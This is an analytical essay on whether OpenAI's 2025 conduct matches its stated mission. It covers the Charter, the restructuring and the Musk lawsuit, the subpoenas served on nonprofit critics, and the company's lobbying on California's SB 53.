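# Is OpenAI's 2025 political and legal conduct consistent with its stated mission?

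## OpenAI's mission, its restructuring and the Musk lawsuit

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever launched it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. The nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business later created under it. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

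In 2025 critics, some of them OpenAI employees, said that the company's legal and political conduct conflicted with this mission. OpenAI's lawyers had sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to nonprofits that had criticised the company. OpenAI had lobbied over SB 53, California's AI safety law, and for a single federal standard. Brockman, its president, had helped to found and fund Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend without limit on elections) that favours lighter AI regulation. OpenAI says that the subpoenas were ordinary litigation, that it wanted consistent rules, and that Brockman donated as a private individual.

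### The mission and the Charter

OpenAI's 2018 Charter is the fullest statement of what it has promised. The Charter gives the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) … benefits all of humanity" and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI says it would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve it.

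OpenAI writes that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own. The company expects to need a great deal of money, but promises to "always diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest among our employees and stakeholders" where these could compromise broad benefit. It also promises not to enable uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". If a safety-conscious project comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, the company commits to stop competing with that project and start helping it.

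OpenAI's Charter contains little about politics. In it, OpenAI promises to "actively cooperate with other research and policy institutions". That promise does not cover legislators, and the Charter includes no commitments about lobbying or lawsuits. Anyone who cites the Charter against OpenAI's conduct in 2025 has to argue from its general duties.

The mission statement in the nonprofit's tax returns has changed more. The programmer Simon Willison collected the statement from each return for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026). The 2016 version described an organisation "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" that wanted to help the world build safe AI. In 2018 OpenAI dropped a promise to share its plans openly. In 2022 it added the word "safely" before "benefits humanity". For 2024 it cut the statement to one sentence about AGI benefiting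 all of humanity, with no mention of safety or financial return.

The loss of "safely" is less serious than it looks. The new line matches the mission sentence in the Charter, which never contained the word, and elsewhere in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 the nonprofit still writes of AI that "safely benefits humanity". The removal of the sentence about financial return is more telling. Altman signed the return in November 2025, about three weeks after OpenAI had finished restructuring so that investors could hold ordinary shares.

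OpenAI has since added to its promises. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that OpenAI needs to ensure that "key decisions about AI are made via democratic processes", and that the company deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny". In June, OpenAI (2026) placed the five principles from that text at the head of its public policy agenda, to guide how it engages in policy. Both texts were published after 2025, so it would be unfair to say that OpenAI's conduct that year broke the promises in them. They are a fair standard for its later conduct, and they show what its chief executive takes the mission to imply.

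### The restructuring

In 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit arm controlled by its nonprofit. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed cap, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. By 2024 OpenAI wanted to replace this arrangement. In an April 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) gave its reasons: computing power kept getting more expensive, rivals could offer recruits and investors conventional shares, and some recent investors had demanded a right to their money back, with interest, if OpenAI did not simplify its capital structure.

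The original plan would have done more than simplify OpenAI's structure. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), it would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business entirely. OpenAI objected to the word "conversion" because the nonprofit would continue to exist, with a valuable shareholding. That was true, but it did not address the complaint that the nonprofit would lose control.

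Two state attorneys general became involved in OpenAI's restructuring because a charity has no shareholders to sue on its behalf. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state. Outside nonprofits had no vote on the restructuring, so they tried to persuade these officials. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AI's Violations of Charitable Trust* argued that California had jurisdiction despite the Delaware incorporation, because OpenAI had built up its assets and did its main work in California. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, sent to both attorneys general in 2025 to oppose the plan, argued that nonprofit control was so central to the mission that giving it up would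 breach the duty owed to the public and exceed OpenAI's legal powers.

In May 2025 OpenAI changed its restructuring plan. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the nonprofit would control the new company and be a large shareholder in it. The new company would be a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Not For Private Gain argued that this was still too weak, because the directors' primary duty would not be to the charitable mission.

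The two attorneys general allowed the deal to go ahead in October 2025, with conditions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The company's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's, and the company must publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out that mission. On "safety and security issues", its directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model. Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) reported that the deal left Microsoft with 27% of the company. The deal also removed the cap on returns.

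The restructuring did not change the mission's wording. Delaware's account of the mission includes "the safe development and distribution of such technology". In a review of the deal's terms, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public change to the mission by September 2026 and the Charter still posted. The reviewers are not neutral, since one of them, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, had received a subpoena from OpenAI. This makes their finding in OpenAI's favour on this point easier to trust. They also noted that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building AGI, although the text commits it to ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it.

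Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". By September 2026, every nonprofit director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board, which makes it hard to picture one board overruling the other. However, Kolter testified in 2026 that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance.

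OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as "safety and security issues", which matters for judging its political conduct. If lobbying over an AI safety law counts, the directors must ignore profit when they decide on it. Otherwise, they may weigh profit against the mission, as in any public benefit corporation. But Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and Governor Newsom signed SB 53 that September, when OpenAI still had its old structure and its for-profit arm was legally bound to pursue the nonprofit's mission.

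### The Musk lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court. He withdrew the case that June and sued again in federal court two months later. His many claims included antitrust violations and racketeering, but the central one was that his gifts of about $38 million had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI's leaders breached it when they turned to making money. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers argued at trial that the gifts came without conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

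In April 2025 OpenAI filed counterclaims against Musk and xAI. It accused him of a campaign of harassment through press attacks, posts to his more than 200 million followers, a "pretextual" demand for corporate records, baseless legal claims and letters urging the attorneys general to act. The main accusation concerned a bid in February 2025, in which investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's board unanimously refused the offer within days. OpenAI called the bid a "sham", alleging that the offer letter came with no evidence of financing and that none of the investors had examined the business. One of them, Ron Baron, had suggested on television that the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence. OpenAI asked the court for damages and an order to stop Musk's alleged campaign.

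Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let these counterclaims proceed in August 2025, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025). She ruled only that the allegations, if true, could support a case. The counterclaims are also relevant to OpenAI's own conduct, because it subpoenaed its nonprofit critics in the same lawsuit after telling the court that a demand for documents can be a form of harassment.

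The judge separated three of Musk's claims for an early trial, which opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk wanted up to $134 billion returned. He also asked for Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. The limit was three years, according to Goldman (2026) in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge immediately adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

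OpenAI won without a ruling on whether it had followed its mission. James Rubinowitz, a lawyer quoted in Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*, said, "The whole thing ended on a calendar." Musk said he would appeal. The trial did not address OpenAI's counterclaims either, so the jury made no finding that Musk harassed anyone. In *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed a Reuters report that a separate suit by Musk's companies against OpenAI, on antitrust grounds, goes before a Texas jury in March 2027.

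### Who acted for whom

Part of the dispute is over which acts count as OpenAI's. The company is responsible when Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, or Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, defends a subpoena or argues for a position on a bill in those roles. Brockman's case is less clear. He is OpenAI's president and was a defendant in the Musk lawsuit, but OpenAI treats his political donations as personal. The nonprofit is a separate case. US law bars charities of its type from taking part in election campaigns, and it reported no such activity on its 2024 return, but that doesn't cover what its officers do with their own money.

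Brockman's wealth is nonetheless closely tied to OpenAI's fortunes. He testified at the trial that the mission was his first priority, but the jury also heard about journal notes in which he considered how to make a billion dollars. According to Local News Matters, he has since made $30 billion. The Charter's promise to minimise conflicts of interest covers employees as well as the company, so the label "private" does not fully settle the question.

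### What "consistent with the mission" can mean

People who argue about whether OpenAI's conduct fits its mission are often answering different questions. One is whether the conduct was lawful, which is for courts and regulators to decide. Another is whether it was normal for a large company, which a comparison with other technology firms can mostly settle. A third is whether OpenAI met the higher standard it sets itself, which can be judged by comparing its promises with its acts. The last is whether the conduct made a good outcome for humanity more likely. This question is closest to the literal mission, but it is the hardest to answer because it depends on which laws would make AI safer and on what would have happened otherwise.

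A subpoena may be lawful and routine but still hard to reconcile with a duty to humanity, and an ugly lobbying campaign may stop a bad law. When OpenAI calls its subpoenas ordinary litigation, it is defending them as lawful and normal, while its critics mostly object that they fall short of that duty.

A mission-driven company can have serious reasons to fight hard. OpenAI argued in its counterclaims that halting a restructuring meant to advance the mission would harm the mission and help competitors who do not share it. A trustee who let a rival tie up the charity's assets in court would be failing the beneficiaries. OpenAI can also point to 2017, when its other founders refused Musk control because, in Sutskever's words, they wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". On that history, OpenAI is following the clause about concentrated power when it resists Musk. A similar argument applies to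 lobbying. If badly drafted laws would slow useful AI or entrench worse actors, silence would leave the drafting to companies with no such mission. OpenAI also said in its Charter that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient" and that it had to be at the technical frontier.

This reasoning equates OpenAI's success with humanity's benefit, so it can justify nearly anything that helps the company. The Charter does not allow this, because in it OpenAI promised to count another developer's success as its own and, in some circumstances, to stop competing.

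The case for restraint toward OpenAI's critics begins with the company's fiduciary duty. Courts have long held trustees to a stricter standard than the ordinary morals of the marketplace. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) takes its title from the best-known statement of that rule, Benjamin Cardozo's opinion in *Meinhard v. Salmon* (1928). OpenAI chose to speak of a fiduciary duty, and it received donations and a tax exemption as a charity. Its beneficiaries cannot sue it as shareholders could, so they rely on two attorneys general, who rely on journalists, legislators and nonprofits to report problems. These critics are also part of the "all of humanity" that OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit, and pressuring them weakens the oversight that outsiders need in order to believe in that mission.

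Restraint would put OpenAI at a disadvantage, particularly against an opponent with Musk's money, and nothing in the Charter requires it to lose lawsuits for the sake of restraint. The argument for fighting hard is strongest against Musk, a competitor who sued the company and tried to buy its assets. It is weaker against people who did little more than criticise OpenAI or propose rules for it, and OpenAI needs a reason beyond its own survival to fight them as hard.

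## OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics

By October 2025, at least seven nonprofits had said publicly that OpenAI had subpoenaed them in the Musk lawsuit (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). None was a party to the case. All had opposed OpenAI's restructuring or asked hard questions about it. One of them, Encode, was also a prominent supporter of SB 53, which California's legislature was still debating when OpenAI's subpoenas arrived.

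### How a subpoena reaches an outsider

Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs subpoenas to people outside a lawsuit. A lawyer for either side can write and sign one without a judge's approval. An adult who is not a party must then deliver it to the person named, which is why process servers come to people's homes.

The lawyer may ask only for material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. Rule 45 also requires the lawyer to take reasonable steps to avoid causing the recipient undue burden or expense. A court can punish a breach, for instance by making the side at fault pay the recipient's legal fees.

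A recipient who thinks a request goes too far can object in writing, normally within 14 days. The objection suspends the duty to hand anything over, and the other side must then negotiate, give up or ask a judge to compel production. The recipient can also go to court first with a motion to quash, which asks the judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena but costs far more than an objection. A recipient who ignores a subpoena risks being held in contempt.

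The First Amendment gives advocacy groups a further defence, because people may stop supporting a cause if an opponent can learn their names. The Supreme Court relied on this in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), when it refused to let the state obtain the civil rights group's membership lists, and in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), when it struck down California's demand that charities name their major donors. Both cases concerned demands by a state, but in *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010) the federal appeals court that covers California applied the principle to a lawsuit in which one side wanted a ballot campaign's internal messages. Once a group shows that disclosure would probably deter its supporters, the side seeking the material must show that it is highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere, and that the request is narrow. *Perry* protected internal discussions of strategy,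 so a group's emails to legislators or journalists have less protection.

### What OpenAI asked of Encode

Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees, had filed an amicus brief (a "friend of the court" filing by a non-party) supporting some of Musk's arguments. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August 2025, one addressed to Encode and the other to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Calvin told Field he was so surprised that he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night.

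He held back the details until Governor Newsom had signed SB 53. According to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), he said he had not wanted the bill to become a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting. On 10 October he published his account on X, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied by posting the document requests. The blogger thezvi transcribed all nine requests in *OpenAI #15*.

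| No. | What OpenAI demanded | Confined to Musk, Meta and their alleged associates? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents on any part Musk played in founding Encode | Yes |
| 2 | Documents on coordination with Musk, the Future of Life Institute, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg in Encode's work concerning OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
| 3 | Communications with the same people and organisations about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Yes |
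| 4 | Documents on any gift, grant, loan or investment from Musk, direct or indirect | Yes |
| 5 | The identity of every Encode funder, with amounts and dates | No |
| 6 | All documents on OpenAI's governance or structure and any change to it | No |
| 7 | All documents on SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI | No |
| 8 | Documents on any involvement by Musk in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| 9 | All documents on the February 2025 bid for OpenAI's assets, or on any other bid | No, but Musk's bid was the main subject |

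OpenAI could have investigated a link to Musk without Nos. 5, 6 and 7. No. 4 already covered money he might have sent through an intermediary, so No. 5 mainly added donors who had nothing to do with him. OpenAI has its own governance records, so it could only have used No. 6 to learn what its critics had said and to whom.

Request No. 7 mentions Musk only after the word "including", so his involvement is an example of what OpenAI wanted, not a limit on it. Calvin said OpenAI was asking for his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. The request doesn't name these groups, but its wording covers anything they wrote to him about the bill.

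Encode sent a written objection and produced no documents. "They have not said anything since," Calvin told Goldman. Kwon gave a similar account. He said that the lawyers on both sides had been civil, that Calvin's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to respond on the rest, and that discovery had closed and the matter was over.

OpenAI was more persistent with Meta, which it suspected of involvement in Musk's bid. It served Meta with a subpoena on 18 June, received objections on 2 July, conferred with it four times and then asked the court to order Meta to produce the documents, according to Quartz's *Elon Musk asked Mark Zuckerberg to help in bid for OpenAI*. Encode's denials may have satisfied OpenAI about Musk, but if Nos. 5 to 7 had mattered much to its case, its lawyers would probably have asked a judge to enforce those requests too.

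### The other recipients

The Midas Project is a watchdog group whose founder, Tyler Johnston, is its only employee. With the Tech Oversight Project, it had published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on the company. It had also organised an open letter about OpenAI's restructuring that drew more than 10,000 signatures. On 19 August a process server went to Johnston's home in Oklahoma while he was away. Johnston then received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for him and one for the group. OpenAI asked for the names of all the group's funders and everything the group held on OpenAI's governance.

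Johnston told Field that OpenAI could have looked up his group's tax form and seen that its income the year before was below $75,000. "If Musk were funding us, he'd have to be very thrifty about it," he said. The breadth of the demand worried him more, because *The OpenAI Files* drew on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Complying fully would in practice have given OpenAI a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring.

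OpenAI's demands to the other groups followed a similar pattern:

- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) reportedly had to produce all its documents on two California bills: SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and AB 501, which might have barred OpenAI's conversion.
- Ekō, a campaigning group, had run a petition to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission.
- The San Francisco Foundation, which had petitioned California's attorney general, received a few questions about Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta along with a demand for everything connected to OpenAI's structure. Judith Bell, its chief impact officer, said that it had told OpenAI's representatives months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.
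- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, received a subpoena on 2 October. Its president, Max Tegmark, had received one personally in August.
- The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) had supported a bill that could have hindered the restructuring. After trying to subpoena it, OpenAI also filed a complaint with California's political ethics regulator, alleging lobbying violations and hidden ties to Musk, as Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025) reported.

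Encode is the only one of the seven known to have filed anything in the Musk lawsuit. Michael Page, a former litigator and former OpenAI employee, wrote that LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō had filed no amicus brief. All three, like Encode, had joined campaigns against the restructuring plans. Kwon pointed out that Johnston's subpoena does not mention SB 53, which weakens the idea of a campaign against the bill's supporters. It also makes the restructuring look like what the subpoenas had in common. OpenAI was demanding its opponents' files on the restructuring while two attorneys general were deciding whether to let it go ahead.

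The subpoenas burdened the groups even when they handed over nothing. Encode's lawyers worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston looked for legal insurance after the subpoenas, but every insurer refused him, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. The subpoenas also added to other nonprofits' unease about OpenAI's restructured foundation, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*.

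### Kwon's defence

Kwon argued that Encode's own filing had led to the subpoena. He wrote that Encode was among the first outsiders to file in support of Musk, and that a group that enters active litigation is "subject to standard legal processes". He also found it odd that a safety organisation would side with Musk. Page replied that Encode was not a party and had filed an amicus brief on one legal question, whether blocking the restructuring would serve the public interest. He pointed out that Delaware's attorney general had filed an amicus brief too. He said that nonprofits file such briefs all the time and that a subpoena in response is "HIGHLY unusual".

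Page had worked with several of the recipients on the *Not For Private Gain* letter, so he is not neutral. But Timothy Lee, a journalist who said he had covered cases like this for 20 years, had never heard of a company behaving this way either.

Kwon gave a looser reason for subpoenaing the groups that had filed nothing. He said several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* reports Johnston's reply that his group was 19 months old. That would date its founding to about March 2024, weeks after Musk first sued, so Kwon's suspicion about the timing was not absurd. But it was weak grounds for demanding all of a group's correspondence about OpenAI's structure.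 Plenty of people opposed the restructuring for their own reasons, including some who disliked Musk. Johnston, for example, had said that Musk ran xAI so badly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison".

Kwon's best point was about funding. He said Encode had not fully disclosed its backers and that OpenAI wanted to know whether the group was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked whether the groups' backers held shares in competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. If a rival were secretly paying for a public-interest campaign, the court and the public would have good reason to want to know.

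Page said that Encode's brief already included funding information, but that information covers only who paid for the brief, not Encode's funding as a whole. His stronger argument is that nobody has a general legal right to learn who funds their critics. He accepted that Musk was a special case because OpenAI's counterclaims accuse him of harassment, so OpenAI could ask outsiders about his part in it if the requests were narrow and well founded. Even by that standard, a demand for every donor is too broad. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, was more doubtful, telling Field that it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of the nonprofits would be relevant, given how speculative the links were.

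Kwon also defended the word "all" in the SB 53 request, No. 7, as standard language that lawyers on each side then negotiate down. Lawyers do often start with broad requests, but Nos. 1 to 4 also begin with "all", and few people objected to the word there. No. 7 is troubling because it asks about SB 53. If Calvin is right that OpenAI never answered the objection, the narrowing Kwon described did not happen with Encode. Grimmelmann said that the approach might suit a fight between "behemoths" but was "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits, since either searching the records or fighting the subpoena would be expensive. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees.

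Kwon wrote that groups with no relevant information could "simply respond that way". That works for the questions about Musk, which Calvin and Johnston both said were easy to answer. But Encode could not give that response to Nos. 5 to 7, because it had funders and messages about SB 53.

Kwon has the better argument about the deputy. He said that OpenAI's law firm had used its usual vendor, that deputies commonly work part-time as process servers, and that the vendor had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Calvin's surprise at the door is hard to reconcile with such a call, and the discrepancy remains unresolved. Even so, Rule 45 calls for personal delivery, and a deputy's uniform is weak evidence of intimidation. Calvin's better complaint is that OpenAI subpoenaed him personally when it could have sent its questions about Musk to Encode's office.

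Lee suggested a more innocent explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon instead called the Encode subpoena "a routine step in litigation", so OpenAI's leadership is responsible for the requests as its lawyers wrote them.

### Musk's money

FLI is the recipient with a clear financial connection to Musk. He gave it $10 million for AI safety research in 2015, which helps to explain why OpenAI named the institute in its requests to Encode. But the gift was ten years old by the time of the subpoenas, and Musk was an early donor to OpenAI too, so an old donation from him is weak evidence of whose side an organisation is on now. Request No. 4 was broad enough to uncover whether any of FLI's money later reached Encode, but even that would not show that Musk directed Encode's work.

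The other evidence is slight. OpenAI suspected a link between Musk and CANI partly because CANI's chair lives in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The couple who own the house explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street. Encode and The Midas Project both deny receiving money from Musk, and OpenAI has published nothing that contradicts them.

OpenAI had stronger grounds for suspecting Meta. Court filings from August 2025 indicated that Musk had approached Zuckerberg about financing the takeover bid, although neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent (Fortune, 2026). This gave OpenAI a reason to question Meta, but it did not connect Meta to any of the nonprofits.

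Reports of the 2026 trial describe no evidence of coordination between Musk and the subpoenaed groups. The trial was a poor test, however, because it did not cover the counterclaims, where such evidence would have belonged. Kwon could also have made the case in April 2026, when he asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk's "improper and anti-competitive behavior". QOSHE's *OpenAI presses for investigation of Musk 'anti-competitive behavior' ahead of trial* mentions none of the nonprofits in its account of his letter.

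### What the court decided

Calvin wrote that a magistrate judge had "chastised" OpenAI over its conduct in discovery. He was referring to a dispute about Musk's bid, on which the court had allowed discovery in July 2025. By late August Musk's lawyers were complaining of "expansive discovery" that they said had no bearing on that phase of the case, while OpenAI's lawyers said their requests were targeted and would "span weeks, not years" (Malay Mail, 2025).

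The magistrate judge then blocked OpenAI from further discovery into the bid. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that this inquiry, and any into the involvement of Meta and Zuckerberg, would have to wait. According to Field, the court reconsidered its earlier permission after seeing the scope of what it said OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening".

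The court objected to the breadth of OpenAI's discovery, but it only postponed one line of inquiry and did not find that OpenAI had tried to intimidate anyone. No court is known to have ruled on the nonprofit subpoenas themselves. The subpoenas continued after the order. FLI's came about five weeks later, eight days before Kwon announced that discovery had closed.

### Criticism from staff and alumni

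Joshua Achiam led the mission alignment team, which OpenAI had set up in 2024 to promote its stated mission. Writing in a personal capacity, and at "possibly a risk to my whole career", he said of Calvin's account that "this doesn't seem great". Achiam agreed that Musk was "out to get us", and thought OpenAI should take part in debates over bills like SB 53. But he argued that it could fight Musk on what was already public, and that it must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He linked this to the mission, saying that OpenAI has a duty to all of humanity and that the bar for pursuing it is "remarkably high".

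Achiam compared the episode with OpenAI's earlier use of non-disparagement agreements against departing staff, which he called the company's most significant crisis to date. He wrote that OpenAI had understood and corrected that mistake. Kwon defended the subpoenas.

Several former insiders were harsher, in posts that thezvi collected. Helen Toner, who sat on the board that briefly removed Altman in 2023, praised some of OpenAI's safety work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about such things. Page thought that the subpoenas were either a fishing expedition or deliberate intimidation, and that either one made criticism expensive because of the legal fees. But Richard Ngo, another former OpenAI researcher, said Lee's phrase "scorched-earth legal tactics"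 was "extremely hyperbolic". He had a point about the wording, since OpenAI sought no damages from the groups and appears to have let Encode's refusal stand.

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that in February 2026 OpenAI broke up the team, moved its seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam the company's "chief futurist". The Chinese business news site 第一财经 (2026) described the new role as nominal, but also reported OpenAI's statement that the staff were still doing similar work. In July, Achiam announced that he would leave on the 24th, after nine years. According to the Chinese site 科学网 (2026), he gave no particular reason and said that one could also work for the mission from outside a frontier laboratory. No public evidence links either change to his post about the subpoenas.

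## OpenAI's lobbying on SB 53 and federal preemption

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, the year after Governor Newsom vetoed Wiener's tougher bill, SB 1047. That bill would have made large AI companies liable for catastrophes their models caused. SB 53 focuses on transparency, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. A California Legislature bill analysis lists Encode as one of the bill's three sponsors. OpenAI later demanded every document the group held on SB 53.

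### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to companies that train "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including OpenAI. The law targets catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model might contribute to such an incident by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

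A large developer must:

- publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks, update it every year and follow it;
- publish a transparency report with each new frontier model;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally;
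- protect employees who report such dangers, and give them an anonymous way to do it.

California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53. The law doesn't require developers to get a permit before releasing a model, and the state doesn't test models itself.

Lawmakers softened the bill in its last weeks. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, they lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, required companies to report some kinds of incident only if they cause harm, and excused false statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith. The Senate gave final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

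### The letter to Newsom

OpenAI made its main public intervention on 11 August 2025, in a letter to Newsom from Chris Lehane. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) did not name SB 53, but its proposal would have applied to the bill. Lehane asked California to "consider frontier model developers compliant with its state requirements" if they signed a parallel framework such as the EU's Code of Practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Code is a voluntary code that helps companies show they are complying with the EU's AI Act, and CAISI tests advanced models.

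Lehane wrote that OpenAI had already committed to working with CAISI and intended to sign the Code. OpenAI would therefore have qualified almost immediately.

Under Lehane's wording, a large developer with only a CAISI testing agreement would have been exempt from nearly all of SB 53. A developer that had signed only the EU Code would have owed duties similar to SB 53's, but mostly to EU officials.

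| SB 53 duty | Developer with a CAISI agreement only | Developer with the EU Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety framework | Escaped | Framework goes to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary only where needed |
| Public report on each model | Escaped | Report goes to the AI Office, with a public summary only where needed |
| Incident reports to California | Escaped | Reports go to EU authorities |
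| Assessments of internally used models | Escaped | Partly covered by reports to the AI Office |
| Whistleblower protection | Probably kept, as part of California's labour law | Probably kept, for the same reason |

Lehane's test also required only that a company sign a framework or an agreement, not that it follow it. A company that joined the EU Code and then neglected it would still have counted as compliant in California.

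The signed law contains a much narrower version of the idea, limited to incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are roughly as strict as the state's, or stricter. A developer may then follow those rules instead of California's, but breaking them also breaks SB 53. Neither an agreement between one company and CAISI nor the EU Code would qualify.

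Lehane's best argument was that federal agencies, unlike a state, can run tests that need classified information and national security expertise. If California gave credit for joining CAISI, more developers might join. But SB 53 did not require the state to run any tests, so it did not duplicate CAISI's work. SB 53 did overlap with the EU Code, and some credit for that overlap would have been reasonable. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the blogger nomadsvagabonds called the whole proposal "regulatory arbitrage", which fairly describes the part about federal agreements.

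In the letter, Lehane also called OpenAI "a non-profit dedicated to building AI that benefits all of humanity". He used the mission to support a request that would have left the public with less information about OpenAI's models.

### Whether OpenAI opposed the bill

Kwon said that OpenAI "did not oppose" SB 53, which seems right in the formal sense. A California State Assembly analysis does not list OpenAI among the groups opposed to the bill. It lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and three other business groups as opposed unless lawmakers amended the bill.

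Lehane's claim that OpenAI "worked to improve" the bill is harder to defend. His letter proposed only ways for developers to be exempt, without strengthening any duty or improving any definition. Calvin said the proposal would have gutted the bill, and he was right in the case of developers with a federal agreement. By September 2026 Lehane was writing that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, which is not a fair account of what the company did while the legislature was debating the bill.

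It is less clear how much OpenAI changed the final text. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, Calvin said the company had worked consistently to weaken the bill. Lehane said its lobbyists had been particularly successful working through the governors of California and New York. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had "an outsized seat at this table". The late amendments made the bill easier on developers, but no public record shows that OpenAI asked for them.

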